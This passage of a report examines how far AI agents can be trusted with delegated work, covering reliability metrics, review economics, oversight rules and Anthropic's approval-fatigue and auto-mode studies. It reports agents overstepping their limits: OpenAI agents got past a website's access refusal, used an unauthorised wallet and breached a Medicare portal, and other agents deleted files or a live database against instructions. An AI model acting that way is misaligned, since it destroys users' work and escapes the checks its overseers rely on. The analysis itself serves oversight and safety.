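The results on predictability matter most to someone who wants to check only some of the work. Recent models are better calibrated, which means their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds in 90% of jobs and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't help anyone choose which jobs to check. To be useful for that, confidence has to be higher for successes than for failures. Agents' ability to separate the two generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

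The study used only two sets of tasks, each with a single harness, so it can't represent all delegated work, and it relied on a language model to judge rule violations. But it helps explain why coding assistants became popular while they were still unreliable. A programmer usually reviews the code before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but "an unacceptable autonomous system".

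### METR's time horizon

METR, the organisation whose tasks Ord used for the constant-risk model, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate and calls this length the model's time horizon. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR runs each model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results:

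success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon at 50% success, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file, as it stood on 6 October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon (95% confidence interval) |
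|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by less than half. This looks like the Princeton result that capability is growing faster than reliability, but the confidence intervals are too wide to prove it. Both estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be 7.8 hours and its 80% horizon 2 hours 20 minutes, making the first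 about three times the second instead of ten times.

Metavert considers the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. But one failure in five is far too many for a ledger, and the curve isn't useful at higher success rates. Extending it to 99% for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 20 seconds with the published figures and nearly 9 minutes with the adjusted ones. Both are extrapolations, and the difference between them shows how little can be learned from the data about very reliable work.

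METR's main tasks come mostly from software and AI research. In July 2025 it used other organisations' tests to compare fields, and estimated horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for programming, mathematics and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing about as fast. METR warned that individual test results were noisy. Models have since improved greatly at screen work, scoring 98% on browser-based office tasks. The comparison did not include bookkeeping or legal drafting, so it doesn't measure how far either lags behind code.

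The strongest models are also becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. When METR (2026) introduced the current set in January, it included only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of these, and the times for the rest are estimates. This helps explain why the upper limit for Opus 4.6 is as high as 60 hours. METR also found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would become about 60 hours by December, and METR would need many more long tasks to measure it. As of October, METR's last logged update was from 8 May, before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 series. METR says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may measure some models late or not at all.

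### A professor's lost files

Even a perfect measure of success over time would give all failures equal weight. In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude saying that it had accidentally deleted the final version of his autumn syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law, and that it believed the files could not be recovered. According to PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026), Claude also reported finding one wrong citation while checking the pages and said it had not edited the notes.

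Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's apology: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Claude was wrong that the loss was permanent. Baude, the professor, recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service that saves earlier versions. He then published the story as a warning to others. Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that nobody has disclosed which Claude model or interface he used, so the cause of the deletion is still unclear.

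Baude gave the agent a dull task that had nothing to do with the syllabus. The most an agent can destroy depends on which files it can reach, but people tend to decide how closely to watch it by how difficult or important the request is. Even a request to renumber pages can expose a whole folder. The critical failures in DELEGATE-52 at least affected the document that the model was supposed to edit, whereas Baude would not have noticed the missing syllabus if he had checked only the page numbers.

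At least Claude told him about the error, so he could look for the files while the old versions still existed.

Averages can hide such harm even when they take severity into account. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The researchers count a minor violation as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 99%, as one that commits a serious violation in 1%. Most people would much prefer the first agent, because losing a year's notes is far more than four times as bad as a small slip. The researchers recognise this problem, keep safety out of their overall average and recommend treating it as a separate requirement.

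*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the severity of agents' failures as "heavy-tailed", meaning that most failures do little harm but a few are catastrophic. It recommends examining everything an agent did during a task as well as the final result.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Baude's loss appears to have been an accident. In other cases, agents deliberately took unauthorised steps to finish a task. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one, an internal model doing a research task downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had initially refused it access. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given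 it. Both models went ahead after expressing doubts in their written reasoning about whether they should.

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

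These cases are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, and that a model can recognise a possible limit and still cross it. They are weaker evidence about the products people use at work. For example, the six cases OpenAI published in September arose while it was training and evaluating unreleased models (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). Developers often give such models difficult tasks and fewer restrictions than a customer would face.

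### How common such cases are

These failures may be a few among an enormous number of successful jobs, and employees delete files by accident too, but the published cases can't confirm that such failures are rare. The number of published cases is almost certainly too low. OpenAI learned of three of the four cases it added in October only months after they happened, and a user who quickly restores a lost file is unlikely to tell a journalist.

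To calculate a useful incident rate, we would divide the number of incidents by the number of jobs in which an agent could change or delete something valuable, for one product over a fixed period. The total number of AI users is the wrong denominator because most questions to a chatbot give the model no chance to delete anything. We would have to search all those jobs, or a random sample, for actions the user had not requested, and record how many of the losses were permanent. Incidents from training should be counted separately and divided by the number of training runs in which the model had similar access. To judge whether agents are worse than employees, we would need the same figures for people doing the same jobs.

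Suppose an office gives agents 50 such jobs a day, or 12,500 in a working year. If one job in a million ends in a permanent loss, the office has about a 1.2% chance of suffering one that year. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 71%. News reports would not be enough to tell these rates apart, and either rate would barely change an average success score.

Ordinary tests are too small to measure the rate of rare, irreversible mistakes. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 jobs without a loss, by the usual 95% rule, which gave an upper limit of 1.2% for 250 patients in Utah. Running the 26 airline tasks five times each gives only 130 runs, so a model with no violations in any of them could still have a true violation rate of more than 2%.

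### Limits that reduce the damage

Users can limit the damage from these failures without knowing how common they are. Backups, restricted permissions and confirmation before deletion all work with existing models.

The best protection for a user like Baude is a backup that the agent can't reach. In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his working files in 103 seconds, although he had told it to change only a test copy. InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) reports that the first ten of his 11 repair tasks had gone well. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 links to the original folders. While clearing out the copy, it followed the links and deleted the original files. It also destroyed the earlier versions that his version control software had saved on the same computer. Nobody has independently verified this account,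 as Cross notes, but the lesson about backups is sound. Dropbox helped Baude because it stored his old versions elsewhere.

A backup cannot recall an email the agent has already sent, and it can restore a wrongly changed amount only if someone notices the error before the service deletes the old version.

Restricted permissions prevent some damage. If Baude's agent could have written only to the folder with the old notes, it could not have deleted his syllabus. Cross recommends enforcing such limits in the file system, because an instruction in the prompt depends on the agent's interpretation. The developer's instruction not to touch the originals was clear, but the agent could still delete them. Rabanser and colleagues mention a similar case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The treasurer could give her agent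 a copy of the ledger in a separate folder, with no links to other files and no access to her bank or email. This is less convenient, since the agent will have to ask whenever it needs something else.

Requiring confirmation before deletion gives the user a chance to stop an action that the agent has permission to take. The harness has to enforce the pause, because an agent that decides when to ask may not ask. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, once made a purchase without getting the required confirmation. The request should also state what the agent will delete. "Delete 48,218 files outside the test folder?" would probably have stopped the developer, whereas "Continue with cleanup?" would have given him little information. The harness should also require confirmation before overwriting, since a model can destroy a file by saving an empty one under the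 same name.

Waiting for an answer would have spoiled Baude's plan to have the job done by the end of lunch. A harness could avoid the wait by moving unwanted files to a holding folder the agent can't empty, then asking him about all of them when he returned.

| Limit | A deleted file | A wrong amount in the ledger | A payment or email sent by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup outside the agent's reach | Restores it | Restores it if someone notices in time | No help |
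| Restricted permissions | Protects files the agent doesn't need | No help if the agent must edit the ledger | Prevents it if the agent can't pay or send |
| Confirmation before the action | Prevents it if the user reads the request | Little help, since the edit looks routine | Prevents it if the user reads the request |

These measures prevent disasters much better than they prevent ordinary errors. With all three in place, the treasurer is unlikely to lose her ledger, but she may still send her board a wrong total. She should also test the backup before relying on it, by deleting a spare copy of the ledger and trying to restore it.

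## How much checking a delegated job needs

Backups and restricted permissions limit what an agent can destroy, but the treasurer still has to decide whether to read the new ledger before she sends it to her board. Reading it takes time, and in most months she may find nothing wrong. Whether it is worth the time depends on how often the agent makes serious errors, how much harm an error would do and how likely she is to notice it.

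### A rule for deciding when to review

A simple rule needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a job contains a serious error
- *L*, the loss if the error gets through
- *d*, the chance that a review catches it
- *r*, the cost of repairing an error that someone has caught
- *c*, the cost of the review

Without review, errors cost *pL* per job on average. With review, the average cost is *c* + *pdr* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, which covers the review itself, the repairs and the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper option when

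*p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*) > *c*

As a made-up example, suppose an uncaught error costs $2,000, a caught one costs $100 to repair, and a review costs $50 and catches 80% of errors. Review is then worth its cost if the agent gets more than about 3.3% of jobs wrong. At a 10% error rate, review saves an average of $152 per job before its own cost, or $102 after it. At 2%, it saves only about $30 before its cost, so it loses money. But if an uncaught error cost $20,000, review would save about $318 per job at the same 2% error rate, well above its $50 cost.

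The right amount of checking depends on the job as well as the model. A treasurer could sensibly send out a guest list unread and review the annual accounts line by line, even if the same agent produced both with the same error rate.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It leaves out the cost of repair but points out that reviewers also make mistakes, such as changing a correct figure. If the treasurer introduced an error into one in a hundred correct ledgers, and each of those errors cost $2,000, the error rate above which review saves money would rise from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

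### Comparing the agent with a person

The treasurer could also give the job to a bookkeeper, who will make mistakes too. Suppose the bookkeeper charges $200 and makes a serious error in 3% of jobs, while the agent costs $5 per job. With the other invented numbers as before, the average total cost per job, including losses from errors, is:

| Who does the job | Loss of $2,000, agent wrong in 2% of jobs | Loss of $2,000, agent wrong in 10% | Loss of $20,000, agent wrong in 2% | Loss of $20,000, agent wrong in 10% |
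|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, no review | $45 | $205 | $405 | $2,005 |
| Agent, with review | $65 | $103 | $137 | $463 |
| Bookkeeper, no review | $260 | $260 | $800 | $800 |
| Bookkeeper, with review | $264 | $264 | $372 | $372 |

The agent is cheaper than the bookkeeper when an error costs $2,000, even if it makes more than three times as many mistakes. At $20,000 per error, an agent that gets 10% of jobs wrong costs more than a bookkeeper whose work somebody reviews. A reviewer who catches 80% of the agent's errors still leaves errors in 2% of its jobs, compared with 0.6% of the bookkeeper's. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the cost of rigorous monitoring may make a person the cheaper choice for high-consequence work.

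An employee may have less reason than her employer to want the AI's work checked. Suppose an uncaught error costs the organisation $2,000 but costs the employee only the equivalent of $500, and she bears the full cost of reviews and repairs. She gains from reviewing only if the error rate is above about 16%, while her employer would want a review above 3.3%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that workers can check too little for this reason alone, without being careless or trusting the AI too much. In the paper's model, a tiny difference in how well people check can also determine whether they review the AI's work or forward it unread. An employer who wants reviews therefore has to give people time for them and treat them as part of the job.

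### Why cheaper checking can matter more than a better model

Switching to a better model can let more errors through if it makes review no longer worthwhile. With the first set of invented numbers, an agent's work is worth reviewing when its error rate is 4%, and 0.8% of its jobs go out with an error after review. If an upgrade lowers the error rate to 3%, review costs more than it saves, and without it all 3% get through. The average total cost still falls, from about $74 to $65, but the board receives nearly four times as many faulty ledgers.

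Suppose that software highlights every changed amount, which cuts the cost of a review from $50 to $10. Review is then worth its cost at any error rate above about 0.7%, so it is worth reviewing the upgraded agent's work again. With review, only 0.6% of its jobs go out with an error, and the average total cost falls to about $29.

A reviewer can also choose how long to check a draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average. An error takes ten minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and wastes ten hours if nobody does. Checking then saves time only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the model's error rate is 10%, and about 9 minutes if it is 5%. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts still go out with an error.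 A better model therefore shortens the review, but fewer errors get through only if checking becomes easier. These results depend on how quickly the returns to checking diminish, and they assume the reviewer knows the true error rate.

Review time also limits how much time a model can save. On a subset of OpenAI's GDPval tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a result. As Lijo points out, someone who spends that long reviewing every result can work at most 3.7 times as fast, even with a perfect model that answers instantly.

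Some jobs are much easier to check than others. In *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem*, Bradshaw (2026) contrasts two jobs: comparing a supplier's prices with a contract, and summarising customer feedback. A reviewer can check the list of changed prices by counting the rows, comparing the totals and looking up the contract clause cited for each change. To check that the summary is faithful, she has to do the reading she wanted to avoid.

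*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested how the form of the output affects the share a person must check to keep the remaining errors to 1%, using four models and six kinds of financial document work. When the models gave only answers, a reviewer had to check 100% of the output, having no basis for choosing what to skip. When the models also had to cite sources and state their confidence, that share fell to 49%, although their accuracy was slightly lower (94.8% compared with 96.2%). But the remaining errors exceeded 1% in three of the 20 set-ups tested this way. The reduction in checking also depends heavily on the task, since the models' confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones in summaries of real company filings.

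Software can also point reviewers to likely errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food assistance payments. In the simulation, when ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time, using them alone typically cost 2.8 times as much as combining them with AI warnings.

### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows *p* when an agent starts a new kind of job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing in advance can't solve this, because nobody can list everything an agent might do, and thorough tests cost more than most organisations can afford. Reviewing the agent's early jobs gives an estimate of *p*, but the estimate has to allow for errors the reviewer missed. If she catches 80% of errors and finds eight in 100 jobs, there were probably about ten.

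Underestimating an agent's error rate usually wastes more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value can lose an average of 33.5 minutes per job, including time lost later to missed errors, compared with about seven minutes for a reviewer who believes it is ten times its true value. In an unfamiliar field, the treasurer should therefore start by assuming that the agent is unreliable.

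Averages are also a poor guide to catastrophic losses. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million and a 5% chance of losing $2,000 both cost $100 on average, but only the larger loss could close the non-profit. Review will miss some of the errors that could cause such a loss, so a backup or a spending limit that the agent can't override is better protection. Lonkar recommends setting a separate maximum rate for each type of critical error, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign, because good results on unimportant details can otherwise hide a dangerous fault.

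The rule applies to one job at a time, but errors may affect thousands of jobs at once. Suppose 5,000 organisations use the same bookkeeping product, and an update makes it misread a common type of invoice. They would all need help at the same time, and there may not be enough accountants to provide it. Anyone who finds the fault can warn the others, so a check is worth much more to the group than to the organisation that pays for it. This is a good reason for the supplier to do some of the checking.

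An AI checker may have the same fault as the model it checks. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) explores this by assuming that the checker is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases but, in the harsher scenarios, in half or all of the cases where a shared problem affects the agents. Such a checker could have a high average detection rate and still miss many of the errors that do the most widespread damage.

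### How many error-free jobs justify less review

If an agent gets a share *p* of its jobs wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* jobs in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% after 299 jobs. About 300 error-free jobs are therefore enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. In general, the number required is about 3/*p*, so the jobs with the most to lose need the longest record. With the invented costs from before:

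| Loss from an uncaught error | Error rate below which review does not pay | Error-free jobs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 3.3% | 90 |
| $5,000 | 1.3% | about 235 |
| $20,000 | 0.3% | about 950 |

The treasurer delegates her ledger once a month, so even 90 jobs would take seven and a half years. She can't shorten this by counting each payment as a separate trial. Lonkar warns that similar documents are not independent, and 300 payments in the same format may all be right or all wrong for the same reason. She would have to rely on results pooled from many users or keep reviewing the ledger.

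A reviewer may also miss errors. If she catches only 80% of them, she needs about 375 jobs in which she finds nothing wrong, instead of 300. A single error doesn't make the record useless, but it raises the number of jobs needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473.

In an experiment by Lijo, a small Claude model drafted 140 short financial briefs without an error. At the stakes Lijo had chosen, review was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, and the 140 clean drafts implied a rate below 2.1%. Lijo concluded that the review could have been skipped, but only because someone had counted the errors. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 independent jobs would be.

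The count starts again when the model or the task changes, because the record covers only the old combination. An office that delegates ten jobs a week needs 30 weeks to reach 300, and the supplier may well replace the model before then. The office can save time by keeping the checked jobs with their correct results and running the new model on them before switching. This is easy with ledgers, because software can compare the results, but harder with memos.

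### Moving from full review to sampling

Manufacturers had to decide how much to check long before AI. As NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling* explains, the US military could not test every bullet during the Second World War, because none would have been left to ship. Testing none could have been disastrous in battle, so inspectors tested random samples. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990) describes a method from 1955 in which inspectors skip some batches after earlier ones have passed.

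*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, applies the same idea to delegated work. Once an agent starts producing complete results, supervision decreases in three stages:

1. Someone reviews every job before anyone uses the result.
2. Someone reviews a sample, and software checks the rest. Teams without earlier data start with a sample of 20%.
3. The agent works within fixed limits, and someone audits its work periodically.

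The framework reduces supervision slowly and restores it quickly. A team needs at least five work cycles without a critical error before it starts sampling, and eight more before it relies on periodic audits. One critical error returns the agent to closer supervision immediately. If each cycle contained only one job, this rule would be far too lenient, since an agent that gets 30% of its jobs wrong has about a 6% chance of completing eight in a row correctly. With 40 jobs per cycle, eight cycles would provide 320 jobs, but someone would have to review them all carefully to support the 1% limit.

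Reviewing a sample of jobs takes longer to reveal a new problem than reviewing every job. Suppose an update raises the share of jobs with errors to 10%, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty jobs they check. They would find the first error after about 12 jobs on average if they reviewed every job, but after about 62 if they reviewed 20% of them, and roughly five faulty jobs would get through in the meantime. The sample should be random, because an agent may do well on the short, simple jobs that are easiest to check. Reviewers should still check every job where an error could cause a large loss.

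*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It adds that oversight should depend on whether people can reverse an action. So even a long record of correct payments is not enough reason to let an agent send large ones without approval.

### Duties that do not depend on cost

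A company that uses AI to screen job applicants loses little when the system rejects a good candidate, but the candidate may miss out on a job. If the company counts only its own losses when deciding how much to check, it will check too little. This is one reason the law requires some oversight whether or not it saves the company money.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, so the article does not generally require someone to check every result. Organisations that use these systems must also have competent people oversee them (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

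FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists hiring, credit scoring and education among the high-risk uses. Oversight duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Sorting a non-profit's payments would not normally count as high-risk, so the treasurer would get no guidance from Article 14.

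Professional rules can apply to much more ordinary work. The American Bar Association's model rules make lawyers responsible for supervising the non-lawyers who assist them. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that how much checking an AI tool needs depends on the tool and the task, but lawyers may not leave matters of professional judgment to the tool alone. A lawyer who checks only one citation in five might save money on average, but that would hardly be a defence if a judge found a false citation among the rest.

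Many of the Microsoft product managers studied by Ulloa and colleagues also considered who would be accountable for a task when deciding whether to delegate it. The researchers surveyed 885 managers and interviewed 15 of them in spring 2025. Managers were more willing to delegate tasks that carried little accountability, and hesitated over work such as product specifications. One had AI write a newsletter but still felt accountable for it because it went out under the manager's name. The study's subtitle, a quotation about accountability having to stay with people, comes from a single participant. It fits much of what the others said, but the study did not measure how many managers agreed.

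The best argument for this view is that accountability gives people a reason to be careful, and gives anyone they harm someone to turn to. A person can lose a job or pay compensation, but a model can't. *HAIF* requires a named person to be accountable for every AI output, even if that person doesn't review it. It similarly argues that nobody has enough incentive to keep reviews thorough if only a process is responsible.

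However, naming a person as accountable achieves little if she has no time to check the work or no authority to stop it. She may take the blame for decisions that others made. A company is often better able than an employee to prevent errors and pay for the harm. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake without blaming an individual employee. Personal accountability is therefore most useful in addition to the company's responsibility.

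The treasurer could still justify the accounts herself, as Mühlhoff requires, without reading every line each month. She would need to be able to explain why a conference dinner counts as travel, and to show her board how many ledgers she had checked and what she had found. A long run of error-free months would not be enough if she couldn't explain the categories.

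## How well people and software catch a model's errors

If the treasurer would overlook most errors, finding none in 20 ledgers gives her board little evidence that the ledgers are correct. In a 2026 experiment, professional testers caught about 14% of planted dangers, while software caught far more. The earlier examples of when review saves money assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of errors. With the same invented costs, a reviewer who catches 14% saves money only if the agent gets more than about 19% of jobs wrong, compared with 3.3% for a reviewer who catches 80%.

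### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how customers supervised Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

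Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but some of the increase would happen anyway, because people who have turned approvals off can no longer refuse a bad step and can only interrupt. The experienced group are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had started about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning.

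An interruption shows that someone was watching, but not necessarily that they caught an error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how many errors people missed in turns they didn't interrupt.

People also supervised complex tasks less. Among businesses that build their own products on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of steps, though more steps also give the agent more chances to make a mistake.

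Nearly half of the actions in this second set of data were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic counted individual actions, which gives extra weight to programming because it takes many small steps. Even so, these records mostly show how programmers behave. Programmers can often run tests afterwards, so the treasurer can't assume that their habits would be safe for her ledger.

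### How often users approve requests

Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission requests by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

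Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, a higher share than for permission requests. A plan arrives once and describes the whole job, while permission requests can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day. Part of the gap must come from differences of opinion, since a user can dislike a plan that contains no mistake. But the gap also suggests that people look harder at a few important decisions than at a long series of small ones.

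Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### An experiment with dangerous commands

To measure how closely people read these requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

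Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A treasurer who clicks "accept" forty times in a row would likewise become less likely to refuse a request.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's project. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), regardless of session length.

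The company had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also had less to lose than someone working on her own files, which may have made them less careful. The study gives no false alarm rate, so we can't tell how many harmless commands the software would have blocked. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous and their text was on the screen. The testers did so poorly that approval requests would be good protection only if greater care made a very large difference.

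Adding human checks to auto mode would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and testers caught six of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The commands it missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These rates support the experiment's finding, but they are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. They also don't cover sessions that the system never flagged.

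In October Anthropic announced that automatic checks would replace approval requests by default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so the change also affects people who use agents for office work. They could easily misread the 89% figure, because auto mode looks for dangerous actions rather than mistakes in the work. If an agent has permission to edit a ledger, changing 1,480 to 1,840 is an ordinary action, even if the new number is wrong.

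The testers' 13.6% is an equally uncertain guide to how well a lawyer or accountant would find an error in a document. A wrong amount has no warning signs, so it is harder to spot than a command to delete a folder. But the treasurer may remember the payment, and she has more at stake in her own books than a paid tester has in a practice project.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when the evidence contradicts it. For example, a model might categorize a hotel bill as travel when the attached receipt reads "dinner for 40 guests". A treasurer who reads the receipt but keeps the category because the model is usually right is showing automation bias, while one who never opens the receipt is being inattentive. The lawyers in the Avianca case may have shown automation bias when they submitted ChatGPT's text of court decisions that neither the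 judge nor the other side could find.

Anthropic's experiment can't show whether a given tester read the command and trusted Claude or clicked without reading it. The falling detection rate suggests fatigue, but growing trust after 50 harmless requests could also explain it.

Fatigue and deference to the model need different remedies. Sending people fewer, more important requests should help with fatigue, but it would do less for a treasurer who reads everything and still defers to the model. She could instead choose categories for a few payments before seeing the model's answers, and then compare them. Deference also makes a high rate of agreement between a person and a model weak evidence that the model is right if the person saw its answer first. Doctors in Utah's prescription trial approved 91% of recommended renewals, and deference could have inflated that figure.

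BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* reports that in a survey by Workday, a business software company, 77% of employees who used AI every day said they reviewed its work at least as carefully as work done by people. Their answers can't be used to measure how many errors they miss, because people don't know about the errors they overlook. The employees may well be right about themselves, though, since they do different work from Anthropic's testers.

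### Time spent correcting AI work

The most widely reported figure for time spent checking AI output comes from Glean, a company that sells AI software for workplaces. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Glean surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reports that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that other work took up more than half of this time. According to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, they spent over six hours a week on what the survey calls "botsitting", which includes checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts.

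Other companies' surveys give lower figures. Workday found that workers spent about 37% of the time AI saved them correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output (Quartz). Zapier, which sells software for automating office tasks, surveyed more than 1,100 American users and found that they spent four and a half hours a week fixing AI output (ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*).

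All three companies sell products that they can present as a remedy, and all of them asked people to estimate their own hours. A larger university survey, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to doubt the size of the savings. It covered 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. In it, 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, or about one in five of the 45% who used AI for work at least once a month. Glean surveyed a narrower group who work mostly on computers, so the results don't contradict each other, but 11 hours is probably too high for a typical user.

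The time spent on corrections also doesn't measure how well people check, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed. An office that forwards everything unread would report almost no correction time, and its colleagues and clients would have to deal with the errors instead. A survey by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory found that recipients took almost two hours to deal with each piece of poor AI work, according to *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*.

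Karen Feigh, an engineering professor at Georgia Tech, says checking is so tiring because it is harder to know when to stop checking than when a piece of writing is finished (Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). The checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Heavy users may also feel less responsible for the result. In a Glean survey reported by HR Dive, 41% of heavy users had blamed AI for bad work, compared with 28% of all users, although heavy users also have more AI work that could go wrong.

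### Comparing documents with a program

A line-by-line comparison, like the one in version control, shows every change but doesn't show which ones are wrong. It works well if the treasurer asks an agent to correct one payment, because any other changed line needs an explanation. But if the task is to split the file by category, one altered amount is hard to spot among hundreds of legitimate changes.

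A check designed for ledgers can solve this problem. A short program could do the following:

1. Read every payment in the original ledger as a date, recipient, amount and purpose.
2. Do the same for all the category files and put their payments into one list.
3. Sort both lists the same way and match the payments one to one.
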